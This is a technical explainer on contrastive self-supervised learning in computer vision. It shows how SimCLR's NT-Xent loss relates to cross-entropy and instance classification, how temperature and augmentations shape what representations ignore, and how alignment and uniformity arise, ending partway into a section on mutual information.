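# Contrastive self-supervised losses as cross-entropy, and how augmentations determine what they learn to ignore

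## What contrastive training does, and the terms needed to describe it

Contrastive learning is a family of methods for training neural networks on data without labels. During training, the network receives altered copies of many inputs at once and learns to match the copies that came from the same input. The matching is useful only because it leads the network to build a representation, an internal description of the data, which people then reuse to classify images, find objects in them or search a collection. Researchers apply these methods to photographs, video, text and images paired with captions.

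Contrastive methods are a form of self-supervised learning, which *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine et al., 2023) describes as inventing a target for each unlabelled image and then using ordinary supervised learning to predict that target. One early method rotated every photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the rotation. The motive is mostly cost. *A survey on design choices for self-supervised learning in computer vision* (Wittscher, 2026) notes that large annotated datasets are expensive and for some purposes do not exist.

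Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trace contrastive self-supervised learning back to work from 2006. It became popular in the 2010s with instance classification, which treats every training image as its own class. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, then reduced the approach to a few parts and called the result SimCLR. Newer systems, including DINOv3, have overtaken SimCLR, but it remains a standard point of comparison. For example, it is the main contrastive baseline in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a study of leukaemia diagnosis.

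### One SimCLR training step

A batch might contain four photographs, one each of a dog, a bicycle, a teapot and a house. The training program makes two copies of each photograph and applies a separate random alteration, called an augmentation, to each copy. SimCLR's augmentations crop out a random part of the image and enlarge it to the original size, sometimes flip it, distort its colours and blur it. The dog might yield a greenish close-up of an ear and a grey picture of the hind legs. Each altered copy is called a view, so four photographs give eight views. The two views of the dog form a positive pair, and for either of them the six views of the other photographs are negatives.

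All eight views go through the same network, which has two parts. The backbone, by default a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, turns a view into a list of 2,048 numbers. The projector, a much smaller network on top, turns those into 128 numbers, the view's embedding. The program then compares every embedding with every other by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

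Each view takes a turn as the anchor. When the anchor is the dog's ear, the other seven views are candidate partners, and the hind legs are the correct one. The program converts the seven similarities into probabilities and computes a loss that is small when the correct partner has most of the probability. It repeats this for all eight views, averages the losses, and adjusts the weights of the backbone and projector slightly to lower the average. Then it starts again with four new photographs. The loss depends only on similarities between views, so nobody has to specify what the dog's embedding should be.

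Real batches are much larger. Chen and colleagues used 4,096 images by default, which gives each anchor one partner and 8,190 negatives. Their largest batches gave each anchor 16,382 negatives. After training, they discarded the projector and kept the backbone. Although the loss acts on the projector's output, the projector's input worked better for later tasks, by more than 10% in their tests.

### Softmax and the cross-entropy loss

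The conversion of similarities into probabilities uses the softmax function, the same one that an ordinary classifier uses. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with three classes: cat, chicken and dog. For one image, the classifier's scores are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.09. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

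The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If it shows a dog, the probability is only 0.103 and the loss is 2.27. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

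The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the correct one. For the chicken image, this is 0.21 for the cat, −0.31 for the chicken and 0.10 for the dog. A training step therefore raises the chicken's score and lowers the other two, the cat's about twice as much as the dog's because the model gave the cat about twice as much probability. In SimCLR, the candidates take the place of the classes, so the negatives most similar to the anchor get the most probability and are pushed away from it most strongly. Chen and colleagues found that this loss gave better representations than two others that lack this weighting, even when they added a procedure to those two for selecting difficult negatives.

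SimCLR divides the similarities by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, which limits the probability the softmax can give the partner. Suppose an anchor had similarity 1 with its partner and −1 with all 8,190 negatives, which is better than any network could achieve for every anchor at once. Without a temperature, the partner would still get a probability below 0.001, because the 8,190 small exponentials add up. At a temperature of 0.1, it would get more than 0.999. Lower temperatures sharpen the probabilities and higher ones flatten them. The full loss is called NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. It belongs to the InfoNCE family of losses, which all use a softmax to pick the true partner out of a set of candidates.

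### Cross-entropy as a mismatch between two distributions

"Cross-entropy" also has an older and more general meaning, from information theory. Let p be the true probabilities of some outcomes and q a model's probabilities for them. The cross-entropy of the two is

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

and it splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p), the entropy of p, measures how uncertain the outcome is even when p is known. KL(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra average loss from predicting with q when outcomes follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

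In the textbook's example, a blurry photograph of a garment has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt, so the entropy is 0.67. A model that predicts these true probabilities gets the lowest possible cross-entropy, which is also 0.67 rather than zero. A model that predicts 90% shirt and 10% T-shirt gets 0.98, of which 0.31 is KL divergence.

The classifier's loss is a special case of cross-entropy. When the label is certain, p puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest, so H(p) is zero and the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct class. Both quantities are therefore called cross-entropy and are easy to confuse in contrastive learning, where both apply.

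In the first sense, the outcome is which candidate in the batch is the partner, and this is certain because the program made the pair. In the second sense, p is the positive-pair distribution, the probability of each possible partner view given one view. For the dog's ear, it covers every crop and colour shift of that photograph that the augmentations could have produced. Nobody can write this distribution down for real photographs. The model's q is the distribution that the similarities between embeddings imply. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2021 result that links the two senses. In an idealised model where the variables behind the images lie on a sphere, the contrastive loss approaches the cross-entropy between p and q, up to a constant, as the number of negatives grows without limit. Training can then shrink only the KL part, because the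 entropy of p depends on the data and the augmentations, not on the network.

### Latent factors, invariance and equivariance

Latent factors are the underlying variables that generate an input, and a network can be described by which of them it keeps and which it discards. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset of images rendered from 3D objects, so the factors are known. They are the kind of object (a teapot, for example), its position, rotation and hue, the position and hue of a spotlight, and the hue of the background. Photographs come with no such list, so their factors are a modelling assumption.

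In this view, an augmentation randomly changes some of the factors. A colour distortion alters the hues but should not move the teapot, while a horizontal flip moves the teapot but should not alter the hues. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the factors that stay fixed "content" and those that change "style".

A representation is invariant to a factor if it does not change when that factor changes. If we recolour the teapot from red to blue, a colour-invariant network outputs the same numbers. Trained networks are usually only approximately invariant, so invariance is a matter of degree.

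Equivariance is a looser requirement, under which the representation changes predictably when the input changes. For example, a network that computes a few numbers for each patch in a grid over an image is equivariant to 90-degree rotation if rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates the grid of numbers by 90 degrees and changes nothing else. If f is the network and T is the change to the input, invariance means f(T(x)) = f(x), and equivariance means f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change in the representation. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.

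An equivariant representation still contains the object's orientation, which an invariant one has lost. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that most modern self-supervised methods in vision train for invariance, and that this can suppress information about orientation, reflection and scale. They kept the invariance objective on the final output but encouraged equivariance in a middle layer. Added to a contrastive method called MoCo-v3, this raised accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs, by 0.84 percentage points. It also improved object detection, where position matters, by 1.7 points on that task's standard measure. These gains are modest, but they suggest that training only for invariance discards useful information.

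### Linear probes

Researchers commonly use a linear probe to find out what a representation contains. They freeze the backbone, run labelled images through it, and train a single layer of weights to predict the label from the backbone's output. For ImageNet, the backbone turns a photograph of a beagle into 2,048 numbers, and the probe combines them into one score for each of the 1,000 classes, then applies a softmax, as in the example with the cat, the chicken and the dog. A linear layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so if the probe succeeds, the class information must already be present in an accessible form. If it fails, the information may be missing or in a form that a linear layer cannot use.

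SimCLR's ResNet-50 classified 69.3% of ImageNet images correctly on this test. A version four times as wide reached 76.5%, matching a normal-width ResNet-50 trained with labels. Researchers have used such probes as a yardstick ever since, and Siméoni and colleagues show self-supervised models catching up with supervised ones on them.

Probes can also test for a single factor. Chen and colleagues added random rotation to SimCLR's augmentations, then trained small networks to predict from the frozen outputs which of four rotations had been applied to a view. These probes were nonlinear, so they could pick up information that a linear one would miss. Guessing would score 25%. The probe scored 25.6% from the projector's output and 67.6% from the backbone's. The projector's output had become almost completely invariant to rotation, while the backbone's still held a good deal of information about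 it. This supports their explanation that the projector, which is discarded after training, is useful because much of the information loss caused by the contrastive task happens there instead of in the backbone.

### Where the choice of what to ignore comes from

Labels determine what a supervised classifier learns to ignore. Brown dogs and white dogs have the same label, so coat colour is a poor guide to the label and training gives it little weight. SimCLR has no such labels, and its loss contains similarities and a temperature but no term for colour, position or shape.

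A better score on the matching task does not guarantee a better representation. When Chen and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05, matching accuracy rose from 87.8% to 90.5%, but the linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 64.4% to 59.7%. They also found that a network trained with only one kind of augmentation could match the views almost perfectly and still learn a poor representation.

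One common explanation of contrastive learning is that it makes representations invariant to nuisance factors. Zaliaduonis and colleagues object that this doesn't explain which factors are nuisances or how the augmentations determine them. They add that a later task may need information that training discarded. For example, colour, which is of little use for telling a dog from a bicycle, helps a lot in telling ripe fruit from unripe.

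What a contrastively trained network learns to ignore must depend partly on the people who choose the augmentations. According to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), the invariance of content is a property of the augmentation, which the user designs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that designing augmentations with knowledge of the subject is arguably a weak form of supervision. Still, a designer who picks a range of crops and colour shifts has not listed the factors to keep, and the network is then trained with an ordinary classification loss, so we still need to explain where the choice of what to ignore comes from.

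## Why SimCLR's loss is a cross-entropy loss over individual images

We can label the images in any dataset without human annotation by numbering them from 1 to M, then train a network to output the number of the image it receives. Cropping a photograph of a dog to one ear or tinting it green does not change its number, so every augmented copy has the same correct answer as the original. This is instance classification, and two substitutions turn its loss into SimCLR's.

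### One class per photograph

In *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues trained networks to identify which image patch an altered copy came from. They cut 32-by-32-pixel patches out of unlabelled photographs, then made 100 or 150 altered copies of each patch by shifting, scaling and slightly rotating it and by changing its contrast and colour. Their larger networks learned to tell apart 16,000 classes, each made up of the copies of one patch, and the resulting features beat the best earlier unsupervised results on four image datasets.

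A classifier of this kind ends in one weight vector per class, and a class's score is the dot product of its weight vector with the network's output. If z is the embedding of a view of image i, and w₁ to w_M are the weight vectors, the loss for that view is

−log [ exp(wᵢ · z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z) ], with j running from 1 to M.

This is the same formula as for the cat, the chicken and the dog. Only the meaning of the classes has changed.

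The loss formula has no term for augmentations, yet it penalises a network that responds differently to two augmented copies of one image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed this by averaging the loss over all copies of an image and splitting the result into two parts. The first is the loss computed on the average of the copies' embeddings. The second is zero only when every copy gets the same probabilities. It is never negative because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function, so the function's average over several sets of scores is at least its value at the average set.

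For example, suppose there are only two classes, dog and bicycle, and two copies of the dog get scores of (3, 0) and (1, 0). Their losses are 0.05 and 0.31, which average 0.18. The average scores, (2, 0), would have a loss of 0.13, so the difference between the copies' scores adds about 0.05 to the average loss. Training can remove this extra loss by making the network's output the same for both copies.

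Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted the price: a network trained on colour changes will be poor at telling black panthers from pumas.

### Replacing weight vectors with embeddings

On ImageNet, instance classification needs about 1.2 million classes instead of 1,000. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, objected to the weight vectors partly because of the cost of training so many. They also pointed out that a weight vector belongs to one training image, so it is of no use for a new photograph, and that the loss never compares two images directly. They therefore removed the weight vectors and used the images' own embeddings instead. With vⱼ for the stored embedding of image j, and with all embeddings scaled to length 1, the loss becomes

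−log [ exp(vᵢ · z / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · z / τ) ]

where τ is the temperature.

An embedding can reasonably replace a class's weight vector because training builds the weight vector out of embeddings. The derivative of the instance-classification loss with respect to wⱼ is (pⱼ − yⱼ) z, where z is the embedding of the current view, pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Each training step adds a fraction of z to the correct class's weight vector and subtracts smaller fractions of z from the others. Over many steps, the dog's weight vector accumulates a weighted sum of embeddings of views of the dog, minus fractions of the embeddings of other images, mainly images embedded near the dog. A single embedding of the dog approximates that sum with more noise but less computation.

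Wu and colleagues stored the embeddings in a table called a memory bank. Each training step updated only the entries for the images in its batch, so an entry could be out of date by a full pass through the data. Cao and Wu (2024) later analysed the gradient of this kind of loss, concluded that the memory bank's update rule needed correcting, and got better results with the corrected rule.

*SINCERE* (Feeney and Hughes, 2023) describes the same step as a choice of how to represent a label. Scoring whether a view belongs to image 17 requires a vector for the label "image 17", and a second embedding of that image can be used as the vector. This embedding can come from an older copy of the network, as in the memory bank, from an average of past networks, or from another augmented copy of the image.

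SimCLR uses another augmented copy. Chen and colleagues also dropped the memory bank and let the other views in the batch serve as the wrong answers, which is the second substitution. With N photographs in the batch there are 2N views, and the loss for anchor i with partner p is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ) ], with k running over all views except i.

Here sim is cosine similarity. The sum has 2N − 1 terms, one for the partner and 2(N − 1) for the negatives, and the full loss is the average over all 2N anchors. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent and credited it to earlier work, including that of Wu and colleagues.

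### One anchor by hand

A batch of two photographs, the dog and the bicycle, gives four views, so each anchor has three candidates. Suppose the anchor shows the dog's ear, and its similarity is 0.8 to the view of the dog's hind legs, 0.2 to the view of the bicycle's wheel and 0.0 to the view of the bicycle's handlebars.

At a temperature of 0.5, the scores are 1.6, 0.4 and 0. Their exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1, which add up to about 7.44. The hind legs get a probability of 4.95 / 7.44, or 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67, about 0.41. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores are 8, 2 and 0, and the exponentials are 2,981, 7.39 and 1. The hind legs now get a probability of 0.997, and the loss is about 0.003. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so the lower loss does not mean the network is better.

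Temperature also changes how much each negative matters. At 0.5, the wheel gets about 1.5 times as much probability as the handlebars, and the gradient pushes it away 1.5 times as hard. At 0.1, both ratios are 7.4.

Mistakes produce a larger loss at low temperature. If the ear had similarity 0.2 to the hind legs and 0.8 to the wheel, the loss would be 1.6 at a temperature of 0.5 and 6.0 at a temperature of 0.1.

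### Where the two losses are identical and where they only resemble each other

NT-Xent is exactly a softmax cross-entropy loss, for any network, data and batch size. The scores are the similarities between pairs of images divided by the temperature, instead of the outputs of a layer of weights, and the label is the partner's position among the candidates. For the example above, a programmer can compute the four-by-four table of scores, set the diagonal to minus infinity so that no view is its own candidate, and pass the table to a standard cross-entropy function with the labels 2, 1, 4 and 3.

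The resemblance to a classifier with one class per training image is looser, because the class vectors have a different origin.

| | Instance classifier | Memory bank of Wu and colleagues | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the class vectors | Learned weights | Stored embeddings from earlier steps | Embeddings of other views from the current network |
| Candidates for each view | All M images | All M images, in practice a random sample | The 2N − 1 other views in the batch |
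| Effect of a training step on the class vectors | Adjusts them directly | None until the image comes up again | Moves them by changing the network |
| Lifetime of a class | All of training | All of training | One step |

SimCLR's classes change from one training step to the next. Candidate 2 may be a crop of the dog's hind legs in one step and a crop of a teapot in the next. Each other photograph also supplies two wrong answers instead of one, because both of its views are candidates. When the anchor is the dog's ear, both views of the bicycle are negatives. When one bicycle view is the anchor, the other is the right answer.

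Batch size therefore affects both the difficulty of the task and the scale of the loss. A network that gave every candidate equal probability would have a loss of log 3, or 1.1, in the example with two photographs, 9.0 with SimCLR's default batch of 4,096, and 14.1 in an instance classifier over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Comparing loss values between these set-ups makes little sense.

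SimCLR's gradients also differ from those of an ordinary classifier. The gradient for the anchor's embedding is exactly the one that a classifier with the same class vectors would give. But SimCLR's class vectors are the candidates' embeddings, which the network also produces, so the same step moves both the anchor and the negative candidates away from each other. A classifier can change one weight vector on its own, while SimCLR can move a class vector only by changing the network, which also moves the embeddings of other images. Theorems that treat weights and embeddings as independent variables therefore do not automatically apply to SimCLR.

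SimCLR can also match views through a shortcut that an instance classifier lacks. Its backbone contains batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each image's values using averages over the images processed alongside it. When a processor handles both views of a photograph in the same small group, those shared averages can reveal which views belong together. Chen and colleagues prevented this by computing the averages over all processors. An instance classifier can process one view of each image per step, so the group contains no matching views.

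Wu and colleagues tested whether it matters where the class vectors come from. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, one with learned weights and the other with stored embeddings. Classifying test images by their nearest neighbours among the training embeddings gave 63.0% accuracy with learned weights and 80.8% with stored embeddings. However, the comparison may have changed more than the source of the class vectors, because only the formula for stored embeddings included the scaling to length 1 and the temperature.

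Later evidence suggests that the scaling explains much of the gap. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Parametric Instance Classification for Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning*, trained a classifier with one learned weight vector for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million images. A linear probe on its features scored 46.5% when the classifier used ordinary dot products and 66.2% when it used cosine similarity and a temperature instead, with nothing else changed. SimCLR scored 64.7% after processing the same number of views. Techniques for handling so many classes raised the classifier's score to 67.3%. This suggests that learned class vectors work about as well as computed ones, as long as the loss compares directions and ignores lengths.

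### Supervised classification as contrast with prototypes

The substitution also works in reverse. We can read the weight vectors of a supervised classifier as embeddings, one for each class, and call them prototypes. The photograph of the chicken is then an anchor. Its partner is the chicken prototype, and its negatives are the prototypes of the cat and the dog. If c₁ to c_K are the K prototypes and y is the correct class, the loss is

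−log [ exp(z · c_y) / Σₖ exp(z · cₖ) ]

which has the form of a contrastive loss with one positive and K − 1 negatives. Gauffre, Horvat and Amini (2024), in *A Unified Contrastive Loss for Self-Training*, state the conditions under which it equals the usual supervised cross-entropy. The classifier must have no bias terms (constants added to each class's score), all the vectors must have length 1, and the temperature must be 1.

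Ordinary classifiers do not meet these conditions. One that did would train poorly, because at a temperature of 1 cosine similarities limit how high the probability of the correct class can go, as they would in SimCLR. At a lower temperature, the equality holds for a classifier that uses cosine similarity and the same temperature, like that of Cao and colleagues. Gauffre and colleagues trained at a temperature of 0.01.

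They used prototypes to combine labelled and unlabelled images in a single loss. A labelled image's partners are its class prototype and other images of its class. An unlabelled image is assigned to a class if the network is confident about it, and otherwise its only partner is its own second view, as in SimCLR. Replacing cross-entropy with this loss in FixMatch, a method for learning from few labels, raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.1% on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset with 25 labelled images per class. The loss is no longer equal to cross-entropy over classes, because images are candidates for one another alongside the prototypes. The same is true of other supervised contrastive losses, which use images of the same class as partners.

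### Training the instance classifier directly

If SimCLR's loss is close to instance classification, then a plain instance classifier should also learn useful representations. Balestriero (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning on a DIET*, tested this with DIET ("Datum IndEx as Target"). DIET takes a standard supervised training program, replaces each label with the image's index, and replaces the final layer with one that has an output for every training image. It has no projector or memory bank, and each step uses one augmented view of each image instead of a pair. Balestriero could not find an earlier method that did this, although the classifier of Cao and colleagues came close, with a projector and cosine similarity added.

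The one setting that DIET needs is heavy label smoothing. The target puts 0.2 of the probability on the correct image and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over all the images, including the correct one. The loss is then a cross-entropy in the general sense, between two distributions. Without smoothing, DIET took as long to train as other self-supervised methods, and sometimes longer. Smoothing made training much faster.

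A linear probe on a 101-layer ResNet trained with DIET reached 71.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, DIET reached 52.5% with a related 50-layer network. Balestriero compared the CIFAR-100 results with figures from other papers, in which SimCLR scored 52.0% with a ResNet-50. That network is smaller and the training set-ups differ, so the gap overstates DIET's advantage. Balestriero concluded that DIET matched other self-supervised methods and often slightly exceeded them.

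DIET's accuracy hardly changed when the batch size went from 32 to 4,096. We would expect this from its loss, because every training image is a candidate at every step, whatever the batch size. In SimCLR, a smaller batch means fewer candidates. Balestriero also found that DIET's training loss tracked the accuracy of the later probe across networks and datasets, so developers can use it to compare settings without labels. SimCLR's matching accuracy does not reliably allow this.

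The drawback is that the final layer grows in proportion to the dataset. A ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers, so an instance classifier over ImageNet would need 2,048 weights for each of 1.28 million images, or about 2.6 billion. At four bytes each, they would take more than 10 gigabytes, not counting the extra values the training algorithm stores for each weight. The memory bank of Wu and colleagues needed about 600 megabytes for a million images, because it stored 128 numbers for each and no gradients.

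Each class also gets little training, since its image comes up only once per pass through the data. Cao and colleagues addressed both problems. They compared each view with only the 65,536 most recent images, which gave the same accuracy as using all of them. They also went through the dataset in overlapping windows, so that most images were used again soon after they were last seen.

Ibrahim, Klindt and Balestriero developed DIET further in *Occam's Razor for Self Supervised Learning* (2024), arguing that projectors, paired views and teacher networks do not improve the representations on datasets of up to a few hundred thousand images. Gan, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) presented a version that needs less memory in *Occam's Razor for SSL*, but they claim competitive results only for small datasets. Neither result shows that plain instance classification could replace contrastive training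 on hundreds of millions of images. DIET's simplicity also makes it easier to analyse, and *DIETing* proves that, under certain assumptions, it recovers the latent factors of clustered data.

DIET's final layer has one output per image, so a small dataset keeps it small. *DIET-CP* (Rodas, Montesino and colleagues, 2025) used DIET to adapt pretrained networks to new fields. It attached this layer to a network and trained it together with the network's last two blocks on up to 1,000 unlabelled images from the new field. Training took less than ten minutes on one processor. Across nine medical datasets, DINOv3's average F1 score, which accounts for classes of unequal size, rose from 74.8 to 79.2 out of 100 with linear probes and from 60.4 to 72.8 with nearest-neighbour classification. Scores also rose on galaxy images.

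The same procedure made DINOv3 worse on the kinds of photographs it already handled well. Its linear-probe score fell from 61.0 to 48.6 on classifying aircraft models and from 77.6 to 69.0 on classifying types of food. Rodas and colleagues cannot yet predict without labels whether the extra training will help or harm.

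## What the loss rewards at its minimum

Even a perfect network would sometimes fail at SimCLR's matching task, because a crop of blank white wall, for example, could come from either the photograph of the dog or the photograph of the house. The best any classifier can do is give each candidate its true probability of being the partner. Training moves the network's predictions towards these probabilities, if the network is flexible enough to produce them.

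### The best possible classifier

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), which introduced the InfoNCE loss, uses Bayes' rule to show what the loss rewards at its minimum. Let x be the anchor and y₁ to y_K the K candidates. One candidate comes from the positive-pair distribution p(y | x). We assume the others, the negatives, are independent samples from p(y), the overall distribution of views.

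If candidate 1 is the partner, the probability of this set of candidates is p(y₁ | x) p(y₂) ⋯ p(y_K). If candidate 2 is the partner, it is p(y₁) p(y₂ | x) ⋯ p(y_K), and so on. Each position is equally likely to hold the partner, so the chance for each candidate is its product divided by the sum of all K products. Dividing top and bottom by p(y₁) p(y₂) ⋯ p(y_K) leaves

P(candidate i is the partner) = r(yᵢ) / Σⱼ r(yⱼ), where r(y) = p(y | x) / p(y).

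The ratio r is how often a view turns up as this anchor's partner, divided by how often it turns up at all. Suppose the dog's photograph yields a crop of white wall 4% of the time and a crop of the dog's tail 1% of the time, while photographs in general yield the wall 2% of the time and the tail 0.01%. The wall is the more common partner, but its ratio is 2 and the tail's is 100. If these are the only two candidates, the tail is the partner with probability 100/102, or about 98%, because the wall is much more likely than the tail to turn up as a negative.

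A softmax produces these probabilities when the exponential of each score is proportional to r. The best possible similarity therefore satisfies

sim(x, y) / τ = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + c(x)

where c(x) is any number that depends only on the anchor, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) also states. The term is free because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In SimCLR, one network embeds both views, so swapping them changes neither the similarity nor the ratio. This forces c to be the same for any two views that could be partners.

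The number of candidates does not appear in the formula, so a larger batch changes the value of the loss but not the similarity function that minimizes it. SimCLR fits the derivation only approximately because its negatives come in pairs from the same photograph and are not fully independent.

Cosine similarity also limits how closely a network can approach the optimum. Scores lie between −1/τ and 1/τ, so at a temperature of 0.5 the largest ratio an anchor's scores can represent is about 55 times the smallest. At 0.1, it is about 485 million times the smallest. A view that could never be the anchor's partner has a ratio of zero, so its optimal score is minus infinity, which cosine similarity can't reach at any temperature above zero.

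### Infinitely many negatives

More negatives make the loss easier to interpret. Let M now stand for the number of negatives. The denominator of the softmax adds one term for the partner to M terms for the negatives. When M is large, the partner's term hardly matters, and the sum is close to M times an average. The logarithm turns this product into log M plus the logarithm of the average. After subtracting log M, the loss tends to

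−E[ sim(x, y) / τ ] + E[ log A(x) ]

Here E is an average over positive pairs in the first term and over anchors in the second, and A(x) is the average of exp(sim(x, y′)/τ) over all views y′. Wang and Isola proved in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) that the gap between the loss and this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, so using four times as many negatives halves the bound on the gap.

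To see the cross-entropy in this limit, we can write down the distribution over partners that the network's similarities imply:

q(y | x) = p(y) exp(sim(x, y) / τ) / A(x)

The distribution q(y | x) starts from the probability of each view, p(y), and raises or lowers it according to the view's similarity to the anchor. Substituting q into the limit gives the average cross-entropy between p(y | x) and q(y | x), minus the entropy of p(y), which no network can change. The loss is therefore lowest when q(y | x) equals p(y | x). Solving for the similarity then gives the logarithm of the ratio p(y | x)/p(y), plus a term that depends only on the anchor.

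Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved the version for latent factors in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They assumed that each image comes from a point on a sphere, that all points are equally likely, and that different points give different images. Since p(y) is then constant, q is exp(sim/τ), scaled to integrate to 1 over the sphere.

They also assumed that the positive-pair distribution is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is a bell curve on a sphere. Its density at a point z is proportional to exp(κ μ · z), where μ is the centre of the bell and κ its concentration. For points on a sphere of radius 1, the dot product equals 1 minus half the squared distance, so the density falls with distance from μ as an ordinary bell curve does, with 1/κ in place of the variance. At κ = 0, the distribution is uniform.

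SimCLR's similarities have the same form, centred on the anchor's embedding, with κ = 1/τ. A view whose embedding points the same way as the anchor's has 148 times the weight of a view 60 degrees away at a temperature of 0.1, and 2.7 times the weight at 0.5.

When both distributions have this shape and the network is flexible enough, q can match p exactly. Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the dot products between embeddings are then proportional to those between the true latent points. This result is the first step towards theorems about recovering latent factors.

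Real augmentations violate the assumption about the shape of p. No crop or colour change turns a teapot into a bicycle, so p is zero over much of the latent space. As Zaliaduonis and colleagues point out, a von Mises–Fisher density is positive everywhere. Therefore q cannot equal p, and the KL part of the loss never reaches zero.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola interpret the same limit without using latent factors. The first term, −E[sim(x, y)/τ], is lowest when the two views in every positive pair have identical embeddings, which they call perfect alignment. The second term, E[log A(x)], is lowest when the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere, which they call perfect uniformity, if some encoder can achieve this.

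Neither alignment nor uniformity is enough on its own. A network that maps every view to the same point has perfect alignment, but all its similarities are 1, so the two terms cancel and the loss is no better than guessing. Scattering views at random gives perfect uniformity, but the network then cannot match any of them.

The two properties usually conflict. With a finite set of photographs, perfect alignment puts all views of each photograph at one point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly. In the model of Zimmermann and colleagues, any latent point can be the partner of any other, so a perfectly aligned network would map them all to the same place. The minimum of the loss is therefore a compromise in which q matches p, so the average distance between partners is the one given by the positive-pair distribution.

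To see the two properties, Wang and Isola trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings that lie on a circle. The contrastive network spread its embeddings around the circle more evenly than an untrained network or one trained with labels, and it kept positive pairs close together. In larger experiments on images and text, measures of these properties correlated closely with performance on later tasks. Training on the two measures alone, with no softmax over candidates, produced representations about as good as or better than those from contrastive training.

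### How temperature shifts the balance

The temperature determines which of the two properties has more influence. Wang and Liu (2021) analyzed the loss's gradient in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. The pull on the positive pair is as strong as the pushes on all the negatives combined, and a lower temperature concentrates those pushes on the most similar negatives, as in the example with the wheel and the handlebars.

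As the temperature approaches zero, only the most similar negative matters, and the loss is zero whenever the partner is closer than that negative. Wang and Liu found that a network trained on this limiting loss learned nothing useful.

At very high temperatures, the loss pushes every negative away equally and depends only on the average similarity. An encoder could meet this weak requirement by putting half of all images at one pole of the sphere and half at the other, because the average similarity would then be zero.

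Between these extremes, Wang and Liu trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They measured how evenly the embeddings spread and how similar embeddings of same-class images were, a similarity they called tolerance.

| Temperature | Linear-probe accuracy | Uniformity (higher is more even) | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 71.5% | 3.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 75.1% | 3.69 | 0.38 |
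| 0.7 | 69.0% | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 63.6% | 3.08 | 0.46 |
| High-temperature limit | 48.1% | 1.74 | 0.53 |

Low temperatures spread the embeddings out but also push apart images of the same class, which are often each other's nearest neighbours. High temperatures keep those images close together, along with positive pairs, but crowd all the embeddings into a small region. On all four datasets Wang and Liu tested, accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a very low temperature improved matching but made the representation worse, although their best temperature for full ImageNet was lower, at 0.1.

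The softmax may matter mainly because it emphasises negatives similar to the anchor. When Wang and Liu kept the high-temperature loss but used only each anchor's 4,095 nearest negatives, accuracy on ImageNet100 rose from 48.1% to 74.3%, close to the best softmax result.

### The mutual-information reading and its critics

For several years, the usual explanation of contrastive learning came from information theory. The mutual information between two views measures how much one reveals about the other. It is the average of log r over positive pairs, in nats if the logarithm is natural. If no two ImageNet photographs could yield the same view, each view would identify its photograph among 1.28 million, and the mutual information would be log 1,280,000, or 14.1 nats.

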